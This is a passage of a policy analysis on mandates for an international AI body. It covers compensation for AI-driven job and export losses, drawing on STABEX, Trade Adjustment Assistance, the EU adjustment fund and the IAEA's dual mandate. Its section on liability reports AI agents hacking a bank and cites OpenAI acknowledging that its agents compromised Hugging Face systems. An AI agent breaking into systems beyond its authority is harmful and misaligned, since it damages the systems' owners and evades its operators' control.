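Compensation is due when a country or worker loses out because of AI, even if no AI company is making a profit, whereas a levy or share fund distributes more money when AI companies do well. Compensation is therefore harder to write into a mandate, because drafters must define the loss, decide how to establish that AI caused it, and specify the event that triggers payment.

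If a call centre's sales from Cebu to American clients fall from $100 million to $80 million, the Philippines loses $20 million in foreign currency earnings. Its national income falls by less than that if the company used to spend part of the money on imported software and send profits to a foreign owner. The workers it lays off lose their wages, and the treasury loses the tax on those wages. A promise to cover "losses from AI" could mean any of these amounts, each lost by someone different.

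### Proof of cause or an automatic trigger

If losses must be proved case by case, the country or the workers file a claim and an official decides whether AI caused the loss. The official may never find out, because the American client may have bought an AI system, moved some work to India and lost customers in the same year, and it has no duty to explain itself to a foreign agency.

The size of a compensation programme depends a lot on how strong a causal link its rules require. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. At first, workers had to show that imports were the major factor in their layoffs and that tariff cuts were the main reason for those imports. The government approved no workers' claims until 1969. In 1974 Congress loosened the test, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. By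 1980 the programme cost about $1.6 billion a year, partly because of a recession in which car makers laid off many workers, and Congress cut it back in 1981. A drafter who writes "caused by AI" without saying how much of the cause AI must be leaves the size of the programme to whoever interprets the phrase.

With an automatic trigger, the body pays without an inquiry when a published figure crosses a set line, for example when a country's service exports fall more than 10 per cent below their average for the previous four years. The Caribbean's shared disaster insurer, CCRIF, works this way. It pays governments within 14 days of a storm because it uses storm measurements and a damage model instead of waiting for a survey of damaged houses.

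The trigger will sometimes release payments when AI did not cause the loss, as in an ordinary recession. It will also pay nothing to a country whose exports stayed flat but would have grown by 10 per cent without AI. A dishonest government could understate its exports, because governments compile the figures themselves and services do not pass through customs.

Comparing a country's office-service exports with its other service exports removes some of the error. If office-service exports fall by 20 per cent and the others by 8 per cent, the body could treat the 12-point difference as the loss from AI. This is crude, since a recession doesn't affect tourism and call centres in the same way. But it needs no information from individual clients, and it seems the best reply to the objection that nobody can prove what AI caused. Unlike a court, which has to be right about the particular case, a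 fund can use a formula that is roughly right on average, if its members agree on it before anyone knows who will claim.

### STABEX

The closest precedent for such a trigger is STABEX, which the European Economic Community created in 1975 for former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Under the original rules, a country qualified if a crop made up at least 7.5 per cent of its exports and its earnings from exporting that crop to the Community fell at least 7.5 per cent below the average of the previous four years. For the poorest countries, both thresholds were 2.5 per cent. Hewitt (2007) recounts in *Compensatory Finance* that a European commissioner presented the scheme as insurance for which Europe would pay the premium.

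STABEX's funding grew from 375 million European currency units under the first five-year agreement to 1.8 billion under the last, and totalled about 5.2 billion over 25 years. Each agreement fixed the amount in advance, so a bad year could exhaust it. When coffee and cocoa prices slumped in 1980 and 1981, STABEX could pay only about half of what countries were entitled to. A fund for AI losses could run short in the same way, because a system good enough to replace call-centre staff in Manila will also replace them in Nairobi and Hyderabad.

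According to Herrmann, Burger and Smit, payment usually came in the year after the shortfall, and such delays could make a country's income less stable. If cocoa prices had recovered by then, the money arrived in a good year. *Financement externe et politique budgétaire*, a study of how governments used the payments, found that they allowed extra public spending when a government's revenue was low but merely replaced other financing when it was high. Delays continued under STABEX's successor, FLEX. Aiello (2009), in *Experiences with Traditional Compensatory Finance Schemes and Lessons from FLEX*, found that its payments between 2000 and 2007 were both late and too small.

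The trigger also applied to one crop at a time. A country could receive compensation for a fall in cocoa earnings while its coffee earnings rose by more. An AI fund that counted only call-centre losses would likewise pay a country whose software exports were booming. Herrmann and colleagues judged that the resulting transfers were arbitrary and depended little on a country's poverty. Nobody kept good track of the spending either. When the European Commission reported on the scheme's fourth year, it had too little information to study how countries had used the 1977 payments, and after the scheme ended it admitted that it couldn't reconstruct where money had gone.

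The IMF ran a similar facility from 1963, but it made loans. Its lending peaked at $2.3 billion in 1983. The IMF then began to demand policy changes from every borrower, which slowed the loans down. When interest charges rose in the 1990s, countries stopped using the facility. According to an IMF review, the facility assumed that shocks are temporary and correct themselves, so a country needs cash rather than changes to its economy.

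AI differs most from commodities such as cocoa and coffee in how long the losses last. Coffee prices recover after a few harvests, but a bank that has replaced its call centre with software probably won't reopen it. An AI fund therefore has to pay for workers to change occupations, and that support has to have an end date.

### Programmes for displaced workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for workers to change occupations, offering retraining and more than two years of income support. Economists have evaluated it unusually well, but their results conflict.

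In 2012 Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet reported on a large evaluation for the US Department of Labor that compared participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment benefit. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group, and the programme's net cost to society was about $54,000 per participant. This was partly because people on a two-year course aren't earning, and many participants finished theirs in the middle of the Great Recession.

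The economist Benjamin Hyman used a more convincing comparison in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some officials who decided claims were more lenient than others, and it was largely a matter of luck which official a group of workers got, so luck separated those who got help from those who didn't. Workers who got help because of a lenient official earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than those who just missed out, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. Strictly, this result covers only borderline cases.

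Another part of the programme topped up the pay of workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that this wage insurance raised employment and earnings and roughly paid for itself. It may suit workers displaced by AI better than retraining, since nobody can be sure which occupations will still exist when a two-year course ends.

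Few of the people who needed help got it from Trade Adjustment Assistance. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American districts exposed to Chinese imports and found that disability benefits rose by about 30 times as much as adjustment assistance. Workers claimed benefits based on their health rather than on why they had lost their jobs.

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which began in 2007, helps workers through their governments. A government applies after a mass layoff, and the fund pays most of the cost of retraining and job-search help. By 2021 it had offered about €652 million for some 160,000 workers, or about €4,000 each. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2013 that approval took 41 weeks on average, and that a third of the money reimbursed income support that national governments would have paid anyway. About 60 per cent of the workers in cases from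 2014 to 2020 found new jobs, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have found work without the fund's help.

The fund has steadily loosened its eligibility rules. It first required 1,000 redundancies and now requires 200. Since 2021, governments no longer have to attribute the layoffs to globalisation or a financial crisis, so layoffs caused by automation qualify. But a threshold based on layoffs is not met when a company keeps its staff but stops hiring, and evidence from the United States suggests that young people looking for a first job are among the earliest to suffer.

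### The climate fund for loss and damage

Governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage for developing countries harmed by climate change. Some of its supporters wanted reparations, but under a decision published by the UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC, the arrangement does "not involve liability or compensation". The fund does not pay out automatically, so countries apply for projects of $5 million to $20 million and wait for a board to decide.

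In the loss and damage fund's first round, 119 countries submitted 176 requests for about $2.8 billion, according to FRLD (2026). The board raised the start-up funding from $250 million to $342 million, about 12 per cent of the amount requested, and postponed its decisions until December 2026. Pakistan's board member said almost 100 of the requests had arrived on the day of the deadline, according to Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026). Rich countries had pledged $822 million by November, and the fund had paid out nothing, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026).

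Nepal turned to the fund after floods in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. The government wrote to the board on 31 August, and seven weeks later the board earmarked $20 million at the fund's first emergency meeting, Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* reports. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the $4.78 billion Nepal estimates it needs for reconstruction, and Nepal still had to submit a proposal before receiving any of it, according to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid*.

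The climate fund is new and may get faster, and because rebuilding takes years, there is some case for reviewing projects carefully. But STABEX had a formula and ran short only in bad years, while the climate fund has little money and no formula, so even a disaster that nobody disputes leads to a negotiation. Under an AI fund modelled on it, losses would also be harder to prove, because losing a call-centre contract doesn't leave visible damage the way a flood does.

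### If the Philippines lost a fifth of its outsourcing revenue

Under a compensation trigger, the Philippines would so far have received nothing. Its outsourcing industry added about 80,000 jobs and $2 billion in revenue in 2025, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026* (2026). That brought revenue to roughly $40 billion and employment to 1.9 million by the industry association's count, though the World Bank puts employment at 1.3 million. The industry makes up more than 8 per cent of the economy. J.C. Punongbayan, in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), notes that it has kept growing despite predictions of its collapse, but that entry-level work is its weak spot. Industry totals can't show how fast it would have grown without AI.

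If revenue fell from $40 billion to $32 billion in 2026 and a fund replaced half the shortfall, the payment would depend on the baseline the fund used to measure the shortfall.

| Baseline | Level | Shortfall | Payment at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2022–2025 | $36.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Revenue in 2025 | $40 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Industry's forecast for 2026 | $42 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

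The UN aims to raise $3 billion for its proposed Global Fund for AI, and the declaration from November's Bridgetown summit named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. With 2025 as the baseline, compensating the Philippines alone would use up the $3 billion in nine months. Even replacing a tenth of the loss would cost $800 million a year. Compensation on this scale therefore needs a levy or another large source of income.

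A forecast is the worst of the three baselines because the claimant's own industry writes it. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports that the association offers one scenario for 2028 with revenue of $50.5 billion and another with $43.3 billion. If revenue were still $32 billion that year, the choice of scenario would change the payment by $3.6 billion.

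If the fund measured losses against a moving average of the previous four years, as STABEX did, payments would phase out even if the loss was permanent. If revenue stayed at $32 billion, the low years would gradually enter the average and bring it down. The fund would pay $2.25 billion in the first year, then about $2.2 billion, $1.75 billion, $1 billion and finally nothing. The total of about $7.2 billion would support a transition without compensating indefinitely for an industry that no longer existed.

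Paying workers directly would be cheaper. If employment fell in line with revenue, about 380,000 people would lose their jobs. Assuming average pay of $6,000 a year, replacing half their wages for one year would cost about $1.1 billion. This would do less to offset the country's lost foreign-currency earnings, but the money would go to the people with the strongest claim to compensation.

Exports and jobs can also move in opposite directions. In the industry's slower scenario for 2028, revenue rises by about $3 billion while employment falls from 1.89 million to 1.85 million. A fund that paid out only when exports fell would pay nothing in this case, so a mandate meant to protect workers needs a trigger based on employment as well.

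### Adaptation, fairness and politics

Economists worry that compensation can discourage a country from developing new sources of income. In the example with the fixed 2025 baseline, every dollar the Philippines earned from a new outsourcing service would cut its payment by 50 cents. STABEX similarly encouraged producers to keep supplying the same crops. The drafter can avoid most of this problem by fixing the schedule of payments once the trigger is met, so that the country keeps everything it earns from new work. Wage insurance reduces the same problem for individuals, because it pays only those who take another job.

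The fairness objection is harder to answer. A garment worker in Dhaka who loses her job to a factory in Viet Nam has the same rent to pay as a call-centre worker who loses hers to software, and it is difficult to explain to her why only the call-centre worker would be compensated. Malawi, which never had a large outsourcing industry to lose, would receive nothing while the Philippines received billions.

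Supporters can reply that those who gain from AI can be identified and could pay for the losses, and that governments have long used special programmes to win consent for a change. President Kennedy, for example, proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance partly to build support for tariff cuts. Both points explain why a special programme might be possible, but not why it would be fair. The European fund takes a better approach by helping everyone caught in a large, sudden loss, whatever its cause. There would be little reason to place a worldwide version in an AI body, however, since most of its payments would have nothing to do with AI. To be fair to poorer countries, the fund could set a higher replacement rate for them, say 60 per cent for the poorest countries and 20 per cent for middle-income ones. At 20 per cent, the Philippine payment with the 2025 baseline falls to $1.6 billion.

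Domestic politics can both reduce the funding for such schemes and influence who benefits. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022, so the Labor Department had to stop approving new groups of workers. In 2024 the European Union cut its adjustment fund's yearly limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, after governments had claimed much less than the limit for years. If voters won't protect these programmes for their own neighbours, they are unlikely to defend one for workers in Manila while AI threatens jobs at home. Donors who do pay may want to choose who benefits. By Hewitt's account, France and the other founding members of the Community saw STABEX as what they got in return for a sugar deal that suited Britain, and designed it so that French-speaking African producers gained first.

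One reply is to run the scheme as insurance, funded by premiums from the countries it covers. If the Philippines had a 5 per cent chance each year of a loss that triggered a $4 billion payment, the fair premium would be $200 million a year, about 0.04 per cent of its economy. Members who have paid premiums hold a contractual claim, which is harder to cut than a gift. But while hurricanes seldom hit every Caribbean island in the same year, AI could hit every service exporter at once, and premiums alone would then not cover the claims. The pool would need outside reserves, perhaps including shares in AI companies.

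### When an AI agent hacks a bank

At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados was asked whether a frontier AI lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. She said yes, and agreed that her government should be able to switch off access to a lab's models in an emergency, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

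Liability of this kind requires a wrongful act, and winning a call centre's clients with a cheaper service isn't wrongful. So the bank in Bridgetown could have a good legal claim, while the 380,000 workers in the Philippine example would have none. The bank's situation is plausible. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its own agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

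In an ordinary negligence case, the bank would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* explains that this is hard with agents because one company builds the model, another builds the tools around it, others run the platform and the cloud, and a customer gives the agent its task. Each controls only a part and can blame the others. According to Dickinson Wright, one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms can't bind a bank that never signed them, but they may shift the cost to a customer with far less money than the developer.

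Even if the bank wins in a Barbadian court, it may be unable to collect. If the developer's assets are in California, the bank has to ask a court there to enforce the judgment, and the developer can argue that Barbados had no jurisdiction over a company with no office on the island.

American law may become stricter. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill in October 2026 that would expose those who build and run AI agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has opposed liability exemptions for AI labs, as FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports. But a small state would still depend on a law that another country can change.

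Treaties have dealt with similar problems. The Vienna Convention of 1963 makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault, requires it to carry insurance, and generally sends all claims to the courts of one country. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, again without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

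An AI treaty could combine these ideas. The developer would pay the bank first, from compulsory insurance, and then recover the money from any customer who had misused the agent. Developers will reasonably object that they shouldn't be liable for what a criminal does after downloading an open model and stripping out its safeguards. Open models probably need an exemption or a shared fund, because otherwise few companies could afford to publish them. The objection is weak for agents that run on the developer's own computers, since the developer can monitor them and shut them down.

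The bank would still have to show whose agent attacked it. A security-only body could help by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do and to let its investigators see them after an attack. It could also write the liability rules, because a developer that has to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them.

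## One body or several, and how combined mandates go wrong

Once a drafter has chosen an economic task, such as retraining displaced workers, they have to decide whether the safety body or another organisation will run it. The choice matters most when the safety and economic goals conflict. Suppose inspectors find that a government receiving $20 million a year to retrain call-centre workers has hidden a large data centre from them. Whether the government keeps the money depends on who can vote to stop the payments, who funds them, and which goal comes first in the mandate.

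| Arrangement | Who votes | Who pays | Which goal wins a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with ranked goals | All members, on everything | All members, through compulsory dues | The goal ranked first in the text |
| One body with separately funded departments | All members, on everything | Compulsory dues for safety; mostly voluntary contributions for the economic work | Whichever goal a majority prefers at the time |
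| Framework treaty with optional protocols | Only the states that joined the protocol in question | The states that joined the protocol | Neither, unless one protocol refers to the other |
| Security body beside existing economic institutions | Each institution's members, under its own rules | Each institution's members and donors | Neither; each institution follows its own mandate |

### Ranking the goals in one body

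The EU treaties rank the European Central Bank's goals. Its primary objective is stable prices, and it supports other economic policies only "without prejudice" to that objective. The US Congress gave the Federal Reserve the goals of stable prices and maximum employment without ranking them, so Federal Reserve officials have to choose when the two conflict.

An AI mandate could similarly put safety first. Its drafters would need to set a threshold, because almost any technology carries some risk. If the safety department could block a programme over the slightest danger, it could stop a hospital from getting a tool for reading X-rays. A workable rule would let safety override the economic goal only when there was a serious risk of harm in another country.

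Ranking the body's goals resolves direct conflicts like the hidden data centre, provided the text also specifies who stops the payments. It helps much less with dividing staff and money, where more visible work could still crowd out safety testing.

Voting is another difficulty. If each of 150 members has one vote and 110 of them receive money, the recipients can set the budget and leave the other 40 to pay for it. The payers are unlikely to join on those terms. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, deals with this by using a double majority. When its council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of participating countries and of countries that provide 60 per cent of the contributions. An AI body could use the same rule for its economic budget, but then either the recipients or the payers could block a payment.

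### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the best-documented example of one body with two separately funded tasks. It checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, work it calls *safeguards*. It also helps countries use nuclear technology in areas such as medicine, farming and electricity through its *technical cooperation* programme.

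Article II of the IAEA's statute contains both goals. The Agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and must ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance doesn't serve any military purpose. The article ranks these goals only in part. The Agency can't knowingly help with a bomb, but the article leaves open whether a country that breaks the rules at one site should lose its aid for a cancer clinic at another.

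The rules for approving projects lean towards development. The Agency's Board of Governors has to consider a project's usefulness, its funding, its health and safety standards, the fair distribution of resources and the needs of poorer regions. The list doesn't mention the risk of weapons, which the Board can consider only under "such other matters as may be relevant". However, each project agreement must commit the recipient to peaceful use and to safeguards. The statute also forbids political, economic or military conditions on aid that are incompatible with its own provisions.

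The Board has 35 members with one vote each. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects 22 of them, and the outgoing Board chooses the other 13 for their advanced nuclear technology. A simple majority can approve a project, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority. Countries with advanced nuclear industries therefore always have seats but can't approve a budget alone.

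Safeguards began slowly. The Agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's book *Inspectors for Peace*. The work grew after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect. The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

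Hibbs (2017) argues in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* that this legal duty made states more willing to pay for safeguards from the regular budget. The Agency's work on reactor safety is not backed by a comparable duty. The IAEA expected to inspect reactors for safety too but abandoned the idea in the 1970s, and its Board has never agreed to make the safety standards binding. This suggests that stating safety as a purpose of an AI body would be much weaker than obliging its members to accept inspections.

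### Two budgets and the deal between them

Under the statute, members share the cost of staff and safeguards on a scale like the UN's, under which richer countries pay more. Aid projects depend mainly on voluntary contributions. Each member has a target for its payment to the Technical Cooperation Fund but no duty to meet it.

Soon after the NPT took effect, countries with advanced nuclear technology and those without it agreed to link growth in the two budgets. Hibbs reports that some participants saw this as a cynical compromise. The first three rows of the table come from Hibbs, and the last comes from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

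| Year | Safeguards | Technical cooperation | Aid per dollar or euro of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $1.2 million | About $5 million | 4.2 |
| 1994 | About $100 million | About $50 million | 0.5 |
| 2017 | €135 million | €90 million | 0.7 |
| 2026 (planned) | €171.4 million | €92.1 million | 0.5 |

The amounts aren't adjusted for inflation, and the categories differ slightly between years. Between 1970 and 1994, each extra dollar for safeguards came with about 46 cents for aid. The deal gave developing countries a reason to accept more inspections, though it didn't keep the budgets equal. It also made inspections more expensive for the countries that wanted them, since they had to pay for extra aid.

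Voluntary funding has been more reliable than it sounds. The aid fund's target for 2024 was €96 million. According to IAEA figures, 111 of 177 members paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The IAEA's Director General told the Board that the fund still reached 95 per cent of its target. It did so because most of the members that didn't pay owed little. The risk is that a large donor will stop paying. The United States had a 25 per cent share in 2007, and at that rate its withdrawal in 2024 would have cost the fund €24 million.

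The separation between the budgets is also incomplete. In 2026 the regular budget provides €31.1 million to manage the aid programme, while about €40 million of planned verification work has no regular funding. An AI mandate that required separate budgets would need to specify who pays shared costs, such as the director's office and computer systems. Otherwise one department could appear well funded while paying for much of the other's work.

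### When a recipient breaks the rules

In September 2005 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The statute allowed the Board to suspend aid if Iran didn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, but didn't require it to. The Agency restricted Iran's aid only in February 2007, after the UN Security Council had banned assistance with sensitive nuclear work. The Director General then identified 22 projects that had to stop or could continue only case by case. If an AI body took the same 17 months to restrict aid, the government with the hidden data centre would collect another $28 million.

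IAEA officials told the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that the agency's staff had no power to limit aid to particular countries, even those in breach (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2009). The head of the aid programme said "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it.

That attitude is easier to defend when a country is only under suspicion. In 2008 the Agency was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. Its Director General thought it would be wrong to block a Syrian aid project, a study for a nuclear power plant, before inspectors had checked those claims. The Board approved the study, although the United States and several others had called approval "wholly inappropriate". If an accusation alone could stop aid, a country could hurt a rival by making one. An AI mandate could let the body pause dangerous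 benefits, such as access to a powerful model, while inspectors investigate, and suspend other benefits only after a finding against the country.

The GAO also found that American experts who screened aid proposals for weapons risks saw only the titles of 1,519 of the 1,565 proposals (97 per cent) they reviewed between 1998 and 2006. Titles can hide these risks, as in Iran's request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which was called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". Reactors of this type can produce plutonium for weapons. The Agency's staff backed the project, but the Board refused it after the United States and others objected.

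The American experts saw some risk in 43 of the proposals, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. The State Department could document its response to the experts' concerns in only one case. None of this proves that the approved projects were dangerous. The State Department said nobody had shown that aid to the countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism had contributed to a weapons programme. The GAO replied that nobody had enough information to be sure.

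The audit is stronger evidence about secrecy than about the quality of the Agency's reviews. The IAEA's safeguards department began checking aid projects in 2004, but it kept the results confidential and denied the auditors basic figures. Members therefore had to approve projects without knowing whether the Agency's inspectors had objected to them. An AI body could let member states' experts read full proposals under a duty of confidentiality, so that they wouldn't have to guess from titles and trade secrets would still be protected.

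### Did nuclear aid spread weapons?

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested statistically whether countries that received IAEA aid for the nuclear fuel cycle between 1972 and 2000 were more likely to have weapons programmes. They separated this aid, which covers work such as producing and processing reactor fuel, from IAEA aid for other purposes. They also controlled for other reasons a country might want a bomb or be able to build one, such as its security threats and economic capacity.

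Countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to have weapons programmes. The aid may have made a bomb cheaper to build by providing trained people and equipment. But a government that already wanted a bomb would have had good reason to ask for this aid, and statistical controls can't fully account for secret intentions. Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also have a large effect on the result.

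If the aid helps countries build weapons, the body should restrict it. If countries that want weapons tend to ask for it, the request is a warning that inspectors need to see. Both explanations are good reasons to keep risky technology sharing and inspections in one organisation, or at least to require the organisation that provides the technology to show inspectors every application.

The finding doesn't support ending all aid. Fuel-cycle projects accounted for less than 6 per cent of the IAEA's project spending in 2010, so a ban on them would have affected little of that spending. An AI body might likewise closely screen access to models with advanced hacking abilities but approve crop-disease tools after a brief check. This distinction would be harder to maintain than in the nuclear case, because one general-purpose model can be used for both hacking and crop disease work.

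### The view that two tasks made the Agency stronger

According to the Wilson Center's summary of her book *Inspectors for Peace*, Roehrlich argues that the IAEA's double mandate was pivotal to its legitimacy and success. On this view, technical aid gave countries a reason to join, and their membership allowed safeguards to spread widely. A body that only inspected might have looked like a tool of the superpowers.

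Her history provides some support. In the early years, developing countries criticised safeguards as discriminatory, and industrial countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024) discusses her evidence that aid was the Agency's "selling point" while safeguards were still rudimentary. Hibbs agrees that aid is the main reason most members belong.

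But countries that join for the aid won't necessarily support inspections. From the 1970s, many developing countries that the aid had helped bring in voted together to resist stronger safeguards while demanding more nuclear technology.

In the roundtable, the historian Akira Kurosaki makes the more basic criticism that Roehrlich judges the Agency's success largely by whether it survived and kept its legitimacy, not by how much it slowed the spread of weapons. Her account also doesn't show what would have happened if the Agency had refused to share nuclear technology. Some countries might have left, but others might have stayed because the NPT required them to accept safeguards.

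Roehrlich's argument and Brown and Kaplow's could both be right, since aid can bring countries under inspection and also help a few of them towards a bomb. For AI, Roehrlich's argument is strongest if the safety body needs nearly every country as a member. It is weaker if the body mainly inspects developers in a few frontier AI states, because those states wouldn't join for the sake of the aid.

Support for the double task remains broad. At the IAEA Board meeting in June 2026, the G77, a large group of developing countries, asked for more opportunities to work on nuclear fusion (G77, 2026). The EU's statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), backed the "demand-driven and non-discriminatory" nature of the aid. This support also makes it politically harder to attach new safeguards conditions to the programme.

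### The American split between regulator and promoter

The United States dealt with a similar conflict by splitting the agency in two. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own safety researchers, were accusing it of playing down doubts about the emergency cooling of reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to a separate agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

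The split gave the regulator its own leaders and budget, but it didn't immediately change the staff's habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. Congress later narrowed the separation when, in 2024, it told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

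The American precedent has limited value for an international body, because a power company can't run a reactor in the United States without a licence, whereas a state can leave a treaty, as North Korea did when it left the IAEA in 1994. If an AI safety body stopped providing benefits in order to focus on regulation, members that had joined for the benefits might leave.

The case for a split also depends on what the economic department does. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the industry it regulated. A department that distributes powerful AI models has a similar conflict, because strict safety rules leave it with less to distribute. One that retrains call-centre workers doesn't, unless its income depends on AI companies' profits. The case for a split is therefore much stronger for technology sharing than for worker support. But inspectors need to see risky requests, which is a reason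 to keep technology sharing close to them. A sensible compromise is to give technology sharing separate managers and a separate budget, and to require it to show the inspectors every application.

### A framework treaty with optional protocols

In a framework treaty, states first agree on general aims and on how they will meet and vote. They then put specific duties into protocols, which are additional treaties that each state can join or refuse. A safety protocol could require inspections, and an economic protocol could create a fund to compensate states for lost service exports. The parties to each protocol would pay for it and vote on it.

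This arrangement lets governments start with easier subjects. After signing a framework convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, European and North American governments agreed in 1984 to share the cost of monitoring pollution, and in 1985 some of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions. An AI treaty could similarly begin with a protocol to measure AI incidents and lost service exports, which would give members common figures before they argued about who should pay.

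The states that matter most to each protocol may stay out of it. The United States ratified the framework convention on climate change in 1992 but never joined the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for rich countries. Frontier AI states might likewise join the safety protocol and refuse the economic one, leaving the fund with many claimants and few donors. Some poorer states might join only the economic protocol, and the government with the hidden data centre could then keep its $20 million without accepting inspections.

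The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons offers a partial remedy. A state has to accept at least two of its protocols to join. An AI treaty could require the safety protocol and at least one economic protocol, so that a state couldn't accept only the part it liked. But if one of the economic protocols required little, such as a yearly meeting on skills, rich countries would probably choose that one.

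Another option is to put the safety protocol into effect first and let it expire after, say, five years unless the economic protocol is also in force by then. This would keep up the pressure to finish the economic talks without delaying inspections. But inspections would end if the talks failed, so a government that disliked being inspected could obstruct the talks until the deadline. It would be safer to let only the increases in the safety budget expire, so that basic inspections would continue even if the talks failed.

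### A security body beside the economic institutions

The last arrangement creates only a security body and gives the economic work to existing institutions. The ILO could measure lost jobs, the IMF could estimate the loss of foreign currency, and the World Bank could pay for retraining. The bodies that negotiate tax rules would deal with profits made abroad.

These institutions give power to different groups. Votes at the World Bank and the IMF depend largely on each country's financial stake. The United States has about a sixth of the IMF's votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85 per cent. At the ILO's annual conference, each country has two delegates from its government, one for employers and one for workers, and all four vote independently. A country that exports services might therefore win sympathy at the ILO but still get no money from the World Bank.

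No common authority would settle conflicts between separate bodies. The World Bank could help a hospital install a model while the safety body was warning countries against using it. The Bank could also keep funding the government with the hidden data centre, because the rules that government broke were not the Bank's. The safety treaty can't require the Bank to stop, but it could authorise an agreement under which the Bank's board considers every serious breach within a fixed period, such as 60 days, and publishes its decision.

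The IAEA has some experience of such cooperation. Its statute allows agreements with related organisations, and it runs a joint centre on nuclear techniques in farming with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. This example supports shared technical work more than shared enforcement, because it is easier for two organisations to work on crops together than to impose a penalty.

The IAEA set up its own aid fund partly because members thought that the UN Development Programme would give most of the money to more developed and powerful states. But Hibbs reports that most of the IAEA's aid still goes to countries that are already moderately developed. A separate fund can have the same bias, so the drafter should compare the rules each institution would likely use to divide the money.

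Existing institutions seem better suited to handle compensation and worker support, because those tasks need labour and trade data more than knowledge of AI. But a treaty shouldn't promise economic help merely with a phrase such as "in cooperation with the World Bank", because countries can't rely much on that promise until the Bank's board has accepted the task and a source of money. If the treaty takes effect only after the board decides, the Bank's shareholders can delay the safety rules. If it takes effect earlier, countries that want compensation need a fallback, such as a small fund under the treaty that starts if the Bank hasn't acted within two years.

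### How tasks accumulate

Organisations tend to take on work that their founders didn't plan, which critics call *mission creep*. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, argued in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001) that the Bank had accepted so many goals that it was becoming unmanageable. Member governments contribute to mission creep when they ask an existing body to handle each new problem instead of paying for a new body.

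A new task can be worth adding to a body's mandate and still lack reliable funding. The IAEA's statute requires it to guard nuclear material in its own possession against theft and sabotage, but doesn't give it the task of helping countries protect theirs. The Agency took up this work as the danger became clearer, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but funding hasn't kept up. The 2026 plan gives nuclear security €7.3 million from the regular budget, while another €43 million of work depends on contributions that the Agency still has to find. Those contributions make up 85 per cent of the total, so donors can largely decide which parts happen. An AI body could end up in the same position if its members added disinformation or children's safety, for example, to its mandate after a scandal.

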